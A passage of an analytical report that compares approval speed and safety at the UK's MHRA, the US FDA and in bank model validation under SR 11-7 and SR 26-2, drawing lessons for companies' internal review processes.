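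New regulations that came into force on 28 April 2026 ended these pauses. They allow 7 days to check that the application is complete, 30 to assess it, up to 60 for the sponsor to respond and 10 to consider the response, for a maximum of 107 days. The new limit is stricter than the old one, though it looks looser, because it includes the sponsor's time.

The regulations also wrote into law a form of tiered review that the MHRA was already using. In *New streamlined notification scheme for lowest-risk clinical trials*, the agency promised a decision within 14 days for the lowest-risk Phase 3 and Phase 4 trials, which mostly test drugs in large groups of patients shortly before or after licensing. It expected about a fifth of new applications to qualify. According to pharmaphorum's *MHRA pledges two-week review for low-risk clinical trials*, a Phase 3 trial can qualify if, for example, American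 or European regulators have already approved its protocol or the drug already has a licence.

In its plans, the MHRA described a scheme that lets these trials be "approved without the need for a regulatory review". The agency relies instead on the drug's record or on work that a regulator has already done. Under a similar procedure called Route B, some changes to trials already under way are now approved automatically unless the agency raises a concern within 14 days. In a six-month pilot, applications took an average of seven days, according to the MHRA's *Launch of clinical trial reforms* (2026).

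The 14-day route probably does little to speed up the average approval. Saving 16 days on a fifth of applications would shorten the average safety review by about 3 days. The sponsor benefits only if the ethics committee also finishes early, because the two reviews lead to one decision. However, the MHRA cites a haemophilia trial under the scheme that began several weeks sooner than expected.

### Where the 91 days came from

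The MHRA's *UK clinical trial approval times twice as fast with AI and reforms* reports the fall from 91 days to 41 and announces a study in the *British Journal of Clinical Pharmacology*. For the study, MHRA staff and the University of Liverpool analysed 4,617 applications for new trials and amendments that the agency assessed between September 2023 and August 2024. The agency assessed 99% of the new trials within 30 days and 99.9% of the amendments within 35.

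These results show that the agency met its deadlines in the first year of its new approach. They cannot show how much it improved, because every application in the study came after the change. The 91-day figure must come from other data, and news outlets disagree about when it applied. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Time to approve UK clinical trials has more than halved, says MHRA* (2025) gives 91 days for 2018 and 41 for June 2025. Digital Health's *AI is helping to speed clinical trial approval times, says MHRA* (2025) places the whole fall between September 2023 and August 2024. The first version is more plausible, because approvals could hardly have averaged 91 days when nearly every first assessment met a 30-day limit.

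A 2018 baseline is also problematic because the Health Research Authority's figures for Combined Review start that year, when the procedure was still a pilot, so the 91 days may describe a small group of early users. The MHRA did not specify in its announcement whether the figure included the time sponsors took to answer questions. The Health Research Authority also changed how it timed ethics committees in 2022, and it attributes part of that year's improvement to the change. Approval has probably become faster since 2018, but the gain could be well under 50 days.

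Another figure given for the earlier average is 150 days. UKPOL's *MHRA Celebrates Faster Trial Approvals and Seeks Input on Real-World Data Use*, a summary of a May 2025 MHRA announcement, states that Combined Review takes 40 days on average, "down from 150". The MHRA gave no earlier average in the announcement and mentioned 150 days only as the prime minister's target for the whole set-up of a trial, so the summary probably presents a target as a baseline by mistake.

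### The backlog of 2023

If the 91 days date from 2018, the backlog of 2023 did not inflate them. A comparison that starts in 2023 would look far more impressive, and would mean much less. In July of that year, according to the MHRA's *Performance Metrics Assessment of Clinical Trial Authorisation Applications and Substantial Amendments*, the first assessment of a trial in patients took 119 days on average, and considering the sponsor's answers took another 18. Trials in healthy volunteers waited 50 days for the first assessment. The agency then cleared most of the queue in a month:

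| Month in 2023 | New trials submitted | New trials assessed |
|---|---|---|
| July | 74 | 38 |
| August | 66 | 320 |
| September | 77 | 93 |

In August the agency assessed 254 more applications than it received. At about 70 submissions a month, that is more than three and a half months' worth, which is close to the 119-day average. Almost all of the delay was therefore waiting time, as in the queue formula above. The MHRA called its timing data for August "not meaningful". From 1 September it reported old and new applications separately, and it said all the new ones met the legal limits.

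The queue grew mainly because staff had left. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Clinical Trials* (2023), the minister Lord Markham blamed "the loss of experienced staff" and the need to train new ones. He said the MHRA had then put considerable resources into the problem. The MHRA also cited rising demand and poor applications, and reported that four new assessors had joined within a year and three more were due to join.

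The legal time limit was already in force while this queue built up, and Combined Review had been compulsory for a year and a half. The agency also already had a form of tiering, a notification scheme for low-risk trials introduced in 2011 (MHRA, *Risk adaption in clinical trials of investigational medicinal products (CTIMPs)*, 2017). First assessments still took four times the legal limit. They became fast again when the agency assigned more staff to them, and the new 14-day route opened only after that. A company that publishes review deadlines without enough reviewers can expect similar delays.

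Once the agency had enough staff, its assessments seem to have taken about as long as the deadline allowed. The MHRA (2026) reported that in September 2026 the median assessment took 29 days against the limit of 30, and that 97% were on time. Some sponsors used to get answers sooner. At the *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022*, Keith Berelowitz of the research company Richmond Pharmacology presented a survey of British units that run Phase 1 trials, the earliest tests in people. First responses had once come within 15 days, but two-thirds of units said that half of their 2022 applications had waited 30 days. In *Patients to benefit sooner as UK boosts clinical trials attractiveness* (2026), the MHRA announced a 14-day route for Phase 1 trials and spoke of "restoring a rapid pathway".

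Software explains little of the recovery, although the MHRA put AI in the headline of its October 2025 announcement. The agency wrote there that AI "is now being introduced", but the last application in the study had come more than a year earlier. One tool helps assessors find problems that came up in past applications, and another checks manufacturing documents in seconds.

### From approval to the first patient

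The second result, the fall from 169 days to 122, covers more of the process. The clock starts when a company applies for approval of a drug trial and stops when the first participant joins. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK Clinical Research Delivery key performance indicators* (2026) reports medians for three half-year periods:

| Application period | Trials with known status | Median days to first participant | Share within 150 days |
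|---|---|---|---|
| April–September 2024 | 83 | 169 | 45% |
| October 2024–March 2025 | 71 | 157 | 46% |
| April–September 2025 | 73 | 122 | 73% |

The backlog did not directly inflate this baseline, because the regulator had cleared it by autumn 2023. Missing data don't explain the improvement either. The status of 11 trials in the last period is unknown, but even if all trials of unknown status in both periods missed the 150-day target, the share meeting it would have risen from 43% in the first period to 63% in the last.

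The figures leave out some slow trials and some of the waiting. The Department of Health and Social Care excludes trials for rare diseases and any trial whose sponsor has said in advance that it does not expect to recruit within 150 days. It also excludes the time sponsors take to answer reviewers' questions. It counts only the first site to recruit, and the Shelford Group's *Research & Clinical Trials* points out that other hospitals in the same trial may open much later.

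The MHRA and the Health Research Authority probably contributed little to the fall to 122 days, although the MHRA cited it as a sign of their contribution. The Health Research Authority's *Making the UK a great place to do clinical trials* (2025) reports that 97% of trials already got a combined decision within 60 days in the year to March 2025. Combined Review now averages 41 days, so faster approval could account for at most about 20 of the 47 days saved, and for only a few if the earlier average was already close to 40, as it was by March 2025. The new regulations cannot have helped, because companies submitted every trial in the table before the regulations came into force.

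Most of the gain must have come after approval, when hospitals agree contracts, prepare staff and look for patients. Several things changed at that stage at the same time. The UK government's *Government drives forward its 150-day clinical trial target* (2026) reports spending of more than £137 million on reforms and research facilities. Of this, £45 million helped health service organisations build capacity to set up trials, and more than £92.5 million supported 35 new centres for companies' research. The drug industry also credits £300 million of its own money. The Health Research Authority's *UK clinical trials reach 150 day set-up milestone* (2026) points to standard contracts, which saved sponsors from negotiating their own, and to technical checks that hospitals share instead of repeating.

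Officials also gave selected trials extra help. HSCNI, the health service in Northern Ireland, described a scheme that selected companies' trials for set-up support to help them meet the 150-day target. Such help may simply move staff away from trials that do not count towards the target. The money, the contracts and the extra help came so close together that nobody can tell from the published figures how much each contributed to the faster times.

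Hospitals are still slow to open studies of all kinds, including those run by charities and universities. Clinical Trials Arena (2026) reported that, of the studies approved in January 2026 that had opened, 56% did so within 60 days, against a target of 90%. Of the studies that opened in January 2026 and went on to recruit, 61% had a first participant within 30 days, also against a target of 90%. Both shares fell sharply during the pandemic and are now roughly back to their 2017 levels of 53% and 61%.

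Even these percentages may be too favourable, because they leave out studies with no recorded opening date. For approvals in September 2025, the department reported that 55 of the 95 studies with a recorded opening date (58%) had opened within 60 days. Another 49 approved studies had no opening date recorded more than six months later. If none of those opened within 60 days, the share falls to 38%, though some may have opened without anyone recording it.

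Faster set-up has not yet brought more patients into companies' trials. According to Capsul News' *UK Trial Approvals Get Faster as Industry Enrollment Falls* (2026), average set-up time was down to 112 days by November 2026, but the number of patients joining industry trials had fallen for a fifth year. Companies started more trials, 578 in 2024 compared with 426 in 2023, though some of that rise may be trials that the 2023 queue had delayed. Matt Westmore, who heads the Health Research Authority, suggested that changes in how companies design studies might partly explain the lower patient numbers.

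### Whether faster approval was as safe

The MHRA says its reforms maintain safety, but the results it announced measure only time. It gave no figures on injuries to participants, trials it later had to stop, or serious problems its assessors missed. This gap matters most for the summer of 2023, when the agency assessed more than eight times as many new trials in August as in July. It may have brought in enough extra people to read each one properly, but the published counts don't show whether it did.

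The 14-day route admits only drugs or protocols with a track record, which is some reason to expect it to be safe. Its weak point, as with any tiered review, is that a risky trial might wrongly qualify. In 2026 The Pharmaceutical Journal wrote that safety oversight under the new rules was coming to depend more on "interpretation and judgment" and less on process. The agency could test the route by also giving a random sample of these trials the full assessment and counting the serious problems the short check missed. A company that lets its teams clear their own low-risk projects could run the same test.

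## Deadlines and published guidelines at the US drug and device regulator

The FDA reviews companies' products from outside, so this case doesn't involve internal review. It is relevant because economists have tested more carefully at the FDA than elsewhere whether clear requirements and deadlines speed up decisions. The agency has decades of records of when applications were filed and decided, and it has clarified its requirements for some products but not others, so researchers can compare decision times between the two groups.

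### Why the first device of its kind waits longer

Makers of high-risk medical devices, such as coronary stents and silicone breast implants, need FDA approval to sell them. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new type spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than later ones, which implies waits of about 28 and 21 months. The devices entered the market between 1977 and 2007, according to MDDI's *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). Earlier research on drugs had found the opposite, an advantage for early entrants.

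Stern, an economist then at Harvard Business School, roughly estimated that such a delay costs a company the equivalent of at least 7% of what it spends to get a new high-risk device on sale. The delay also uses up 16 to 21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, according to *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, a Smith School of Business account of a talk she gave on the research.

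The obvious explanation is that reviewers need time to understand an unfamiliar technology. Stern also considered a second explanation, which *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* describes as uncertainty about the content and format of the application. The company does not know which data to collect, and the agency does not know how to judge the results of different kinds of studies. The two problems usually occur together, so separating their effects requires cases where the technology is familiar but the requirements are unsettled.

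FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* describes one such case, implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. The FDA first approved one in 1983. From 1998 it put some modified versions under a new product code, the label it uses for a type of device. These versions were still delayed, though the agency had been evaluating defibrillators for years. The modifications may have raised some new technical questions, which could explain the delay. But across her whole sample, Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was.

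### What published guidance changed

The FDA published formal guidance on what applications for nine types of device should contain and how reviewers would evaluate them. Approval times for later entrants then fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business. An earlier version of the research gave reductions of 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents, 5.5 for other stents placed in blood vessels, 4.9 for catheter ablation devices and 2.8 for heart valves.

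This is the best evidence so far that clear review is faster than unclear review. The agency was the same and review remained compulsory throughout. The comparison is between earlier and later devices of the same type, so differences between device types, such as stents and heart valves, cannot explain the drop.

The FDA did not publish its guidelines at random times, however, because it can write useful guidance only after it has learned something about a device. By then, its reviewers might have become faster anyway. Stern found little effect of technological novelty, which makes this learning less likely to explain the whole 6.1 months, but it could explain part.

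The measured time also starts when the company submits its application, so it excludes the trials that come before. If guidance leads a company to run a two-year trial instead of the one-year trial it had planned, the review may finish six months sooner while the device reaches patients six months later. Guidance could also spare a company an unnecessary trial, and the time saved would then be greater than the measured amount. The approval records alone do not show which happens more often.

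Stern notes that her finding about pioneers applies to devices that eventually won approval and stayed on the market. If a vague standard led the FDA to reject good devices, or companies to abandon them, the 7.2-month figure does not include those losses.

The share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers of a new type of device than among followers. Stern's interpretation is that small firms avoid going first because they cannot afford the delay, but they may instead lack the money to develop a new type of device under any rules. If Stern is right, unclear review also stops projects before anyone submits them.

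Guidance also usually comes too late for the first company to develop a new kind of product, which applies before the guidance exists. Stern recommends that companies and the FDA meet very early in a product's development to work out evaluation standards before the company applies. A company's own reviewers face the same problem with the first project of any new kind.

### Less checking instead of clearer checking

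Two other device studies concern how much review is required. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, with the heaviest requirements for Class III, and it sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class. *Regulating the Innovators*, by Rogers, found that moving device types from Class III to Class II led to a large increase in patent filings, and that the new patents drew more citations and had higher market values. Moving them from Class II to Class I led to only a modest increase in filings. Small firms with little regulatory experience accounted for the largest gains.

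Patenting rose most when a moderate review replaced a heavy one, and much less when a moderate review was reduced further. But patents measure invention, and a patented device may never reach a patient. Makers of lightly reviewed devices can also still be sued for injuries. Rogers cites a $1 billion settlement over a Stryker hip implant. A company would not face that kind of pressure over an internal tool that harms nobody outside the company.

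In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) used a model of the device market to weigh what doctors and patients learn from testing against its expense and delay. They could not distinguish American requirements from those that would produce the greatest total benefit, and they concluded that the European Union, which required less testing, could gain from more. If they are right, the information from testing justifies some of the delay at the FDA.

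### Fees in return for deadlines

While guidance covers what a company should submit, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 dealt with how long the company waits for an answer. Drug companies pay the FDA fees that fund its drug reviews, and in return the agency commits to target dates. By 2008 it promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or within 6 months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. A refusal or a request for more data counts as a decision.

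Drug approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, attributes about two-thirds of that ten-month decline to the original act and its first renewal. KFF Health News cites higher averages for almost the same years, falling from 33 months to 19, which is nearly the same proportional drop. The act's share of the decline is less certain than the decline itself, because calculating it requires an estimate of how approval times would have changed without the law.

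The act supplied money and deadlines together, so we cannot tell from the fall in approval times which of them mattered. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) provide some evidence that the money helped. In 843 drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, they found that review times shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 staff the FDA added. The amount of funding for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from taxpayers or companies. Deadlines may also have helped by making managers move staff to overdue files. But the UK's deadline did not prevent a backlog in 2023, when there were too few reviewers.

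Berndt and colleagues also found that most of the act's effect came in its first five years, from 1992 to 1997. Adding staff to an overloaded queue would produce that pattern. In the earlier example with 9.5 arrivals a week, raising capacity from 10 to 12 a week saved 1.6 weeks per project, but raising it again to 14 would save less than 0.2. The FDA is far more complicated than a single reviewer, but a company adding reviewers should probably expect diminishing returns too.

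### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Faster review could have let through more unsafe drugs. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Industry funding of the FDA*, compared the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons before and after the act and found no statistically significant difference. That is mildly reassuring, but companies withdraw few drugs, so the comparison could easily miss a real increase. A drug can also injure many people without being withdrawn.

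In a March 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the deadlines had concentrated approvals in the weeks just before they fell due, and that drugs approved in those weeks were more likely to have safety problems later. They interpreted this to mean that reviewers who run short of time sometimes approve a drug while they still have doubts.

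The FDA replied that the study contained errors. In a letter to the journal that July, Carpenter acknowledged mistakes but said the agency's own records had errors too, and he stood by his conclusion. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% (about 13) later had severe safety problems, such as the need for a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. With so few cases, a handful of wrong dates in the records could change the result substantially.

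The deadline effect seems more likely than not to be real, though its size is very uncertain. Reviewers finish easy applications early, so the drugs still under review near the deadline may be riskier to begin with. But if that fully explained the pattern, drugs that took even longer should have had at least as many problems, and the 2008 study found fewer problems among drugs that got additional time and scrutiny.

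It is consistent with the stable withdrawal rate. Extra staff may have improved the average review while deadlines made some last-minute reviews worse. The withdrawal rate also misses safety problems that lead only to a stronger warning, because those drugs stay on sale.

### A decision in one to two months

In June 2025 the FDA went much further and announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a pilot scheme to cut reviews from the usual 10 to 12 months to one or two months. According to McGovern (2026) in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, a drug had to serve one of five national priorities, including affordability and moving production to the United States. The company could submit parts of its application as it completed them and had more contact with reviewers. The review team made its own recommendation, a council of specialists discussed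 it with senior officials, and the usual FDA centre made the final decision under the same legal standards as for any other drug.

By November 2026 the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, while nine remained in the programme. Those totals do not show how many decisions met the two-month target. The scheme brought approval forward by eight months or more for several drugs. Cutting eight months from a 10-to-12-month review leaves two to four months, so some of these approvals may still have missed the target. The nine remaining drugs had not necessarily missed it, because a company can hold a voucher before it finishes its application.

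The voucher also did not speed up every approval on the list. The FDA approved one of the most recent, the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib, on a timeline typical for breakthrough cancer drugs under its existing procedures, and the voucher council never vetted it. Because officials chose drugs they considered important, others might also have moved quickly without the voucher. The figures can also leave out some of the review time, because companies submit parts of an application early and reviewers can start reading them before the official clock starts.

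Critics objected to both the speed and the selection. RAPS's *DIA*, reporting from a conference in Philadelphia, quotes Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, calling the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". McGovern relays concerns that the FDA favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, for instance by lowering prices. RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* reports that even industry groups, whose members are likely to benefit, want more openness about the pilot and about how it would become permanent. The approvals are too recent to show whether these drugs will have more safety problems than others.

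The scheme may also have slowed other drugs. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an agency still short of staff after a mass departure the year before. When reviewers are scarce, prioritizing one application usually delays another, and a fair evaluation would count that delay against the months saved.

Commissioner Marty Makary, who had launched the vouchers, left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded none since. In November, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme. Reuters said companies can still apply but their applications do not advance, and that career scientists have taken back control of the timelines for the nine remaining drugs. The health department disputed that the programme had been shelved and said the pilot was continuing while officials reviewed feedback from a public hearing in June.

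### What carries over to a company's own review

Stern's result on guidance probably carries over best to internal review. A company can write down what evidence each kind of project needs and how reviewers will judge it, and there is no obvious reason this would help a stent maker but not a product team. The gain may be smaller than for device makers, since a product team can ask the reviewer directly what is missing, but it may be larger in companies that have never written their requirements down.

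Deadlines carry over less well to internal review. The FDA can meet its target by refusing a drug or asking for more data, and the applicant cannot dismiss the reviewer. An internal reviewer whose deadline falls the day before a planned launch will find it much harder to say "not yet". If missing the date counts as a failure and a bad approval comes to light only a year later, the reviewer has good reason to approve. A company that sets deadlines should therefore count a reasoned refusal as meeting the deadline, and check whether projects approved in the last few days before it cause more trouble than the rest.

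A regulator can also make commitments that are harder to reverse than a firm's internal rules, which the firm can change at will. The FDA's user fee targets have lasted through many commissioners because companies pay for them and Congress has repeatedly renewed the arrangement, although KFF Health News notes that no law requires the agency to meet them. A drug company can plan a trial lasting years around published requirements because it expects them to stay in place. If an executive at a firm can waive the internal review standard for a favoured product, or add a requirement a week before launch, other teams have less reason to prepare for the standard and it will save them less time.

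A regulator's policies can also lack that kind of stability. The vouchers were one commissioner's project, and awards stopped when he left. In July 2026 the agency's new leadership also retreated from policies that Makary had announced in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. Most internal review policies resemble the vouchers more than the user fee act, because the executives who adopt them can drop them without anyone else's consent. A company could make its promise firmer by requiring the board to approve changes or by writing its review standard into contracts with customers, but it would then be slower to correct a bad rule.

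## Model validation in banks

Banks check their own models, so their experience is closer to internal review at other companies than drug approval is. Government examiners later judge how well the banks' reviewers did the work. From 2011 to 2026, American banks organised this review around SR 11-7, a letter from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026 a looser letter, SR 26-2, replaced it. No study seems to have estimated how either letter affected the speed at which banks adopt models. The evidence comes from surveys, lobbying letters and meetings between firms and their regulators.

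### What SR 11-7 expected

The 2011 guidance defined a model broadly, as any "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates (quoted in Consumer Bankers Association, 2025). A formula that predicts loan defaults qualifies, and so does one that estimates how many depositors will leave if interest rates rise. A chatbot is harder to classify. It runs on statistics, but the association, a lobby for retail banks, points out in its letter to the White House that it is unclear whether a paragraph of text is a quantitative estimate. In its handbook for examiners, the OCC told banks only that AI tools may count as models.

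Once something counted as a model, regulators expected the bank to list it in an inventory, document how staff had built and tested it, and validate it. Validation is testing by people who did not build the model. They check whether the design makes sense, whether the predictions match what later happened, and whether the model keeps working as conditions change. The board and senior managers had to oversee the whole system.

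Regulators call the standard for this work "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) keeps the term. A reviewer needs enough expertise to find a flaw, enough independence to report it, and enough standing in the bank to get it fixed. Standing strongly affects speed, because a validator whom the head of lending can overrule will delay deployment very little, though such a validator will also do little to protect the bank.

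Banks divide responsibility for their models among three groups. The first line is the business units that own and use a model. The second line is the risk and compliance staff who check the first line's work, and it usually includes the validators. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two follow the bank's policies. In a survey by ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, model risk staff at 89% of institutions reported to an independent control group such as the risk department.

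SR 11-7 was guidance, but banks treated it almost like law because examiners could criticise them for weak practices. The Consumer Bankers Association complains that examiners could do this even when a model had harmed nobody.

### One credit model from idea to use

In a hypothetical example, a bank wants a model that predicts which credit card applicants will fall three months behind on payments. The card team records the model's purpose and enters the model in the bank's inventory. Because the bank will use the model to decide thousands of applications a month, the model risk staff put it in the highest risk tier. Analysts then request data on past customers and wait for permission to use it. They build the model, test it on data from customers they had left out when building it and on data from a later year, and document their work.

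A validator who did not help build the model reads the file, reruns the tests and compares the results with those of a simpler model. She notices that the data cover only applicants the bank accepted under its old rules, so the model's predictions for the kind of people the bank used to reject are guesses. She also finds that in the one weak year in the data, 5% of customers fell behind on payments, while the model predicted 3%. The analysts spend six weeks buying credit bureau data and rebuilding the model, and then she checks it again.

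A committee approves the model on condition that the bank caps credit limits for the newly eligible applicants during the first year. Engineers connect it to the application system, test it there and switch it on. The card team then compares predictions with missed payments every month, and the validators review the model again every year or two.

As with the hospital boards, review time excludes preparation, which here means the documentation that the analysts wrote for the validator. But attributing the entire project's length to review would greatly overstate the delay it caused. The six weeks of rebuilding are the hardest part to classify, because they delayed the launch but also kept the bank from lending money based on guesses.

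### What changed on 17 April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued SR 26-2, which narrows the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

For the models that remain, the amount of review depends on materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output, measured, for example, by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and a model that helps meet a regulatory requirement ranks higher than one that does not. If a bank considers a model immaterial, its staff may only need to list it, monitor its performance and notice if it becomes more important. The credit card model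 above would still get a full validation, but a model that forecasts calls to a branch helpline probably would not.

Validation still generally comes before a model's first use. In urgent cases, a bank may use a model before validating it if the bank tells the people affected about the model's limitations and considers controls such as a cap on use. This shortens the wait, but the bank temporarily accepts more risk.

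The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with unusually complex models may also need it. They also state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) qualifies this, ruling out criticism for non-compliance "alone". According to a footnote in the guidance, supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The guidance therefore reduces risk officers' reasons to fear examiners but does not remove them.

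SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions itself to carry out tasks. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its general risk management. *Model Risk Management* (2026), which the OCC published the same day, says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

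Other documents have partly filled the gap. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that in June examiners began asking banks about AI during routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

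On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the American government's new term for AI. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, whatever the technology. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, stresses that the framework sets no new expectations for banks. But banks can read the questions their examiners are likely to ask, and many will probably prepare for them as if they were requirements.

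### Why a model can take more than a year

The most specific figure on delay comes from McKinsey, a consultancy that advises banks on this work. In 2022 it surveyed model risk executives at 27 North American banks. According to its *Scaling analytics across financial services*, a model could take 15 to 18 months to get from idea to use.

Validation accounts for only part of that time. McKinsey found problems at every stage. Cumbersome access controls delayed data, and legal and compliance staff joined late. Developers wrote documentation by hand and worked on systems that did not match those used later. Validators started late and often waited for a finished model, although they could have checked parts of it earlier. After approval, engineers had to deal with the mismatched systems again.

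McKinsey does not break down the months by stage. It proposes changes across the whole process that could cut the total by half. If validation took 4 of 16 months, for example, halving validation alone would save 2 months, or an eighth of the total. The respondents also run model risk departments, so they may have been quick to see problems in other departments. The survey has no comparison group, so it does not show how long the same banks would have taken with a lighter check or with none.

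The growing number of models can cause long delays even if nobody works more slowly. In McKinsey's data, American banks' model inventories grew by about 31% from 2021. *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, McKinsey's later survey of European banks, found that the number of validations had risen by more than 10% in a year and that about 80% of banks expected more models to need validation the next year.

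Such growth can cause long delays, according to the queue formula from the start of this report. Suppose a team can validate 20 models a year and receives 17. The average model then takes 4 months from submission to decision. If submissions grow by 10%, to 18.7 a year, the average rises to more than 9 months. Exempting a fifth of those models from full validation would cut the average to about 2.4 months, provided the exempted models would otherwise have taken as much of the team's time as the others.

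Risk.net's *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, part of the trade publication's 2026 study of 44 banks, reports banks' complaints that they spend scarce staff time validating models of limited importance. The same study found that model risk teams were getting more AI work but no more resources. These are banks' opinions of their own workload, but they come from several dozen institutions and fit the growth in McKinsey's figures. If the banks are right, SR 26-2's lighter treatment of immaterial models could shorten the wait for validation of important ones.

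The gain may be smaller than it looks, because some banks already had this freedom. In ProSight's survey, which ran before SR 26-2 came out, about 30% of institutions were not validating their lowest-risk models. Under the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, a small bank with a few moderately complex models might also have needed to do less. Much of the excessive review could therefore have come from how examiners and banks applied SR 11-7, and new guidance will not necessarily change their habits.

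Bank lobbies make stronger claims about delay. The Bank Policy Institute told the White House that applying the 2011 guidance to generative AI had delayed approval of new or updated tools by up to nine months, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025). Nine months is the longest delay claimed, and PYMNTS gives neither an average nor the number of tools affected. The institute was asking for narrower rules at the time, so it had good reason to choose a striking case. It also wrote to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, in a joint letter with the Institute of International Bankers, a lobby for foreign banks in the United States. They warned that rigid checklists for AI would slow adoption.

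The Consumer Bankers Association also argues that the 2011 guidance slows banks' adoption of AI, for two reasons. Banks are unsure whether the guidance applies to a given AI tool, so they delay or avoid using it. And where the guidance does apply, banks must document and validate even low-risk tools before launch. Clearer rules would fix the uncertainty, but reducing the work on low-risk tools would take fewer rules. It also calls the guidance an effective foundation and wants the same principles to apply to lenders that are not banks, which would slow its members' competitors too.

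Risk.net's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* reports that some senior model risk executives at American banks opposed the Bank Policy Institute's call for repeal and wanted consistent supervision. Their departments owe much of their authority to SR 11-7, so they are no more neutral than the institute, but they also know how banks treat a validator's objections when no examiner backs them.

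### Rules that help and reviewers who delay

The best evidence that such rules can help comes from Britain. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three meetings on AI, one with smaller and UK-focused banks, one with the largest international banks and one with insurers, and it published a summary in February 2026. Several participants called the UK's rules on model risk (SS1/23) a pragmatic way to enable responsible use of AI. They liked rules that set principles and desired outcomes but let firms decide how to meet them. Most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

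SS1/23 received this praise even though, according to McKinsey, its formal definition of a model brought more systems under review and raised expectations of how banks manage them. However, the participants were talking to their own regulator, with the finance ministry and a second regulator listening. They spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks to them, but that does less to encourage candour with the people in the room than with the public. The summary also contains no deployment times.

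The same summary reports that second-line staff remain cautious about AI and that this "may delay AI deployment pipelines". Participants gave two possible reasons for the caution: few risk staff have the skills to assess AI, and risk departments want to be able to prove full compliance to supervisors. Participants disagreed about whether the caution was excessive.

Firms can praise the rules and complain about the delay without contradicting themselves. They find the rules enabling compared with detailed AI rules or with not knowing what the regulator wants, but they think the second line could decide faster under the same rules. An American report supports the first comparison. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), financial institutions said they had been more cautious about AI where they were unsure how regulations would apply. GAO warns that its interviews, which included four banks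 or credit unions, do not represent the whole industry.

The flexibility of the rules may also cause some of the delay. A rule that sets a goal without prescribing a method lets a bank try an AI system that the regulator did not anticipate. But the bank's risk staff must then work out what evidence will satisfy an examiner, and a cautious team will collect more than it needs. For example, several participants said that validators traditionally try to understand how a model turns each input into an output, which is barely possible for a large language model. A team that keeps trying could spend months without making the system any safer. These participants wanted more emphasis on testing what a system does, monitoring it and limiting the damage it can cause.

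Some participants suggested that the regulator share examples of good and bad practice. Stern's results on medical devices suggest this could help, since the FDA reviewed devices faster after it explained what it wanted for each type. The UK regulator moved toward this in November 2025, when it published its observations on how firms were applying SS1/23 to AI.

SR 26-2's promise of no criticism should speed up American risk staff if they were slow mainly because they feared examiners, but it should change little if they were slow because they lacked skills or colleagues. ProSight's respondents, at banks of every size, reported that they needed more staff. Validators have an interest in asking for more validators, but the growth in the number of models suggests that they are right.

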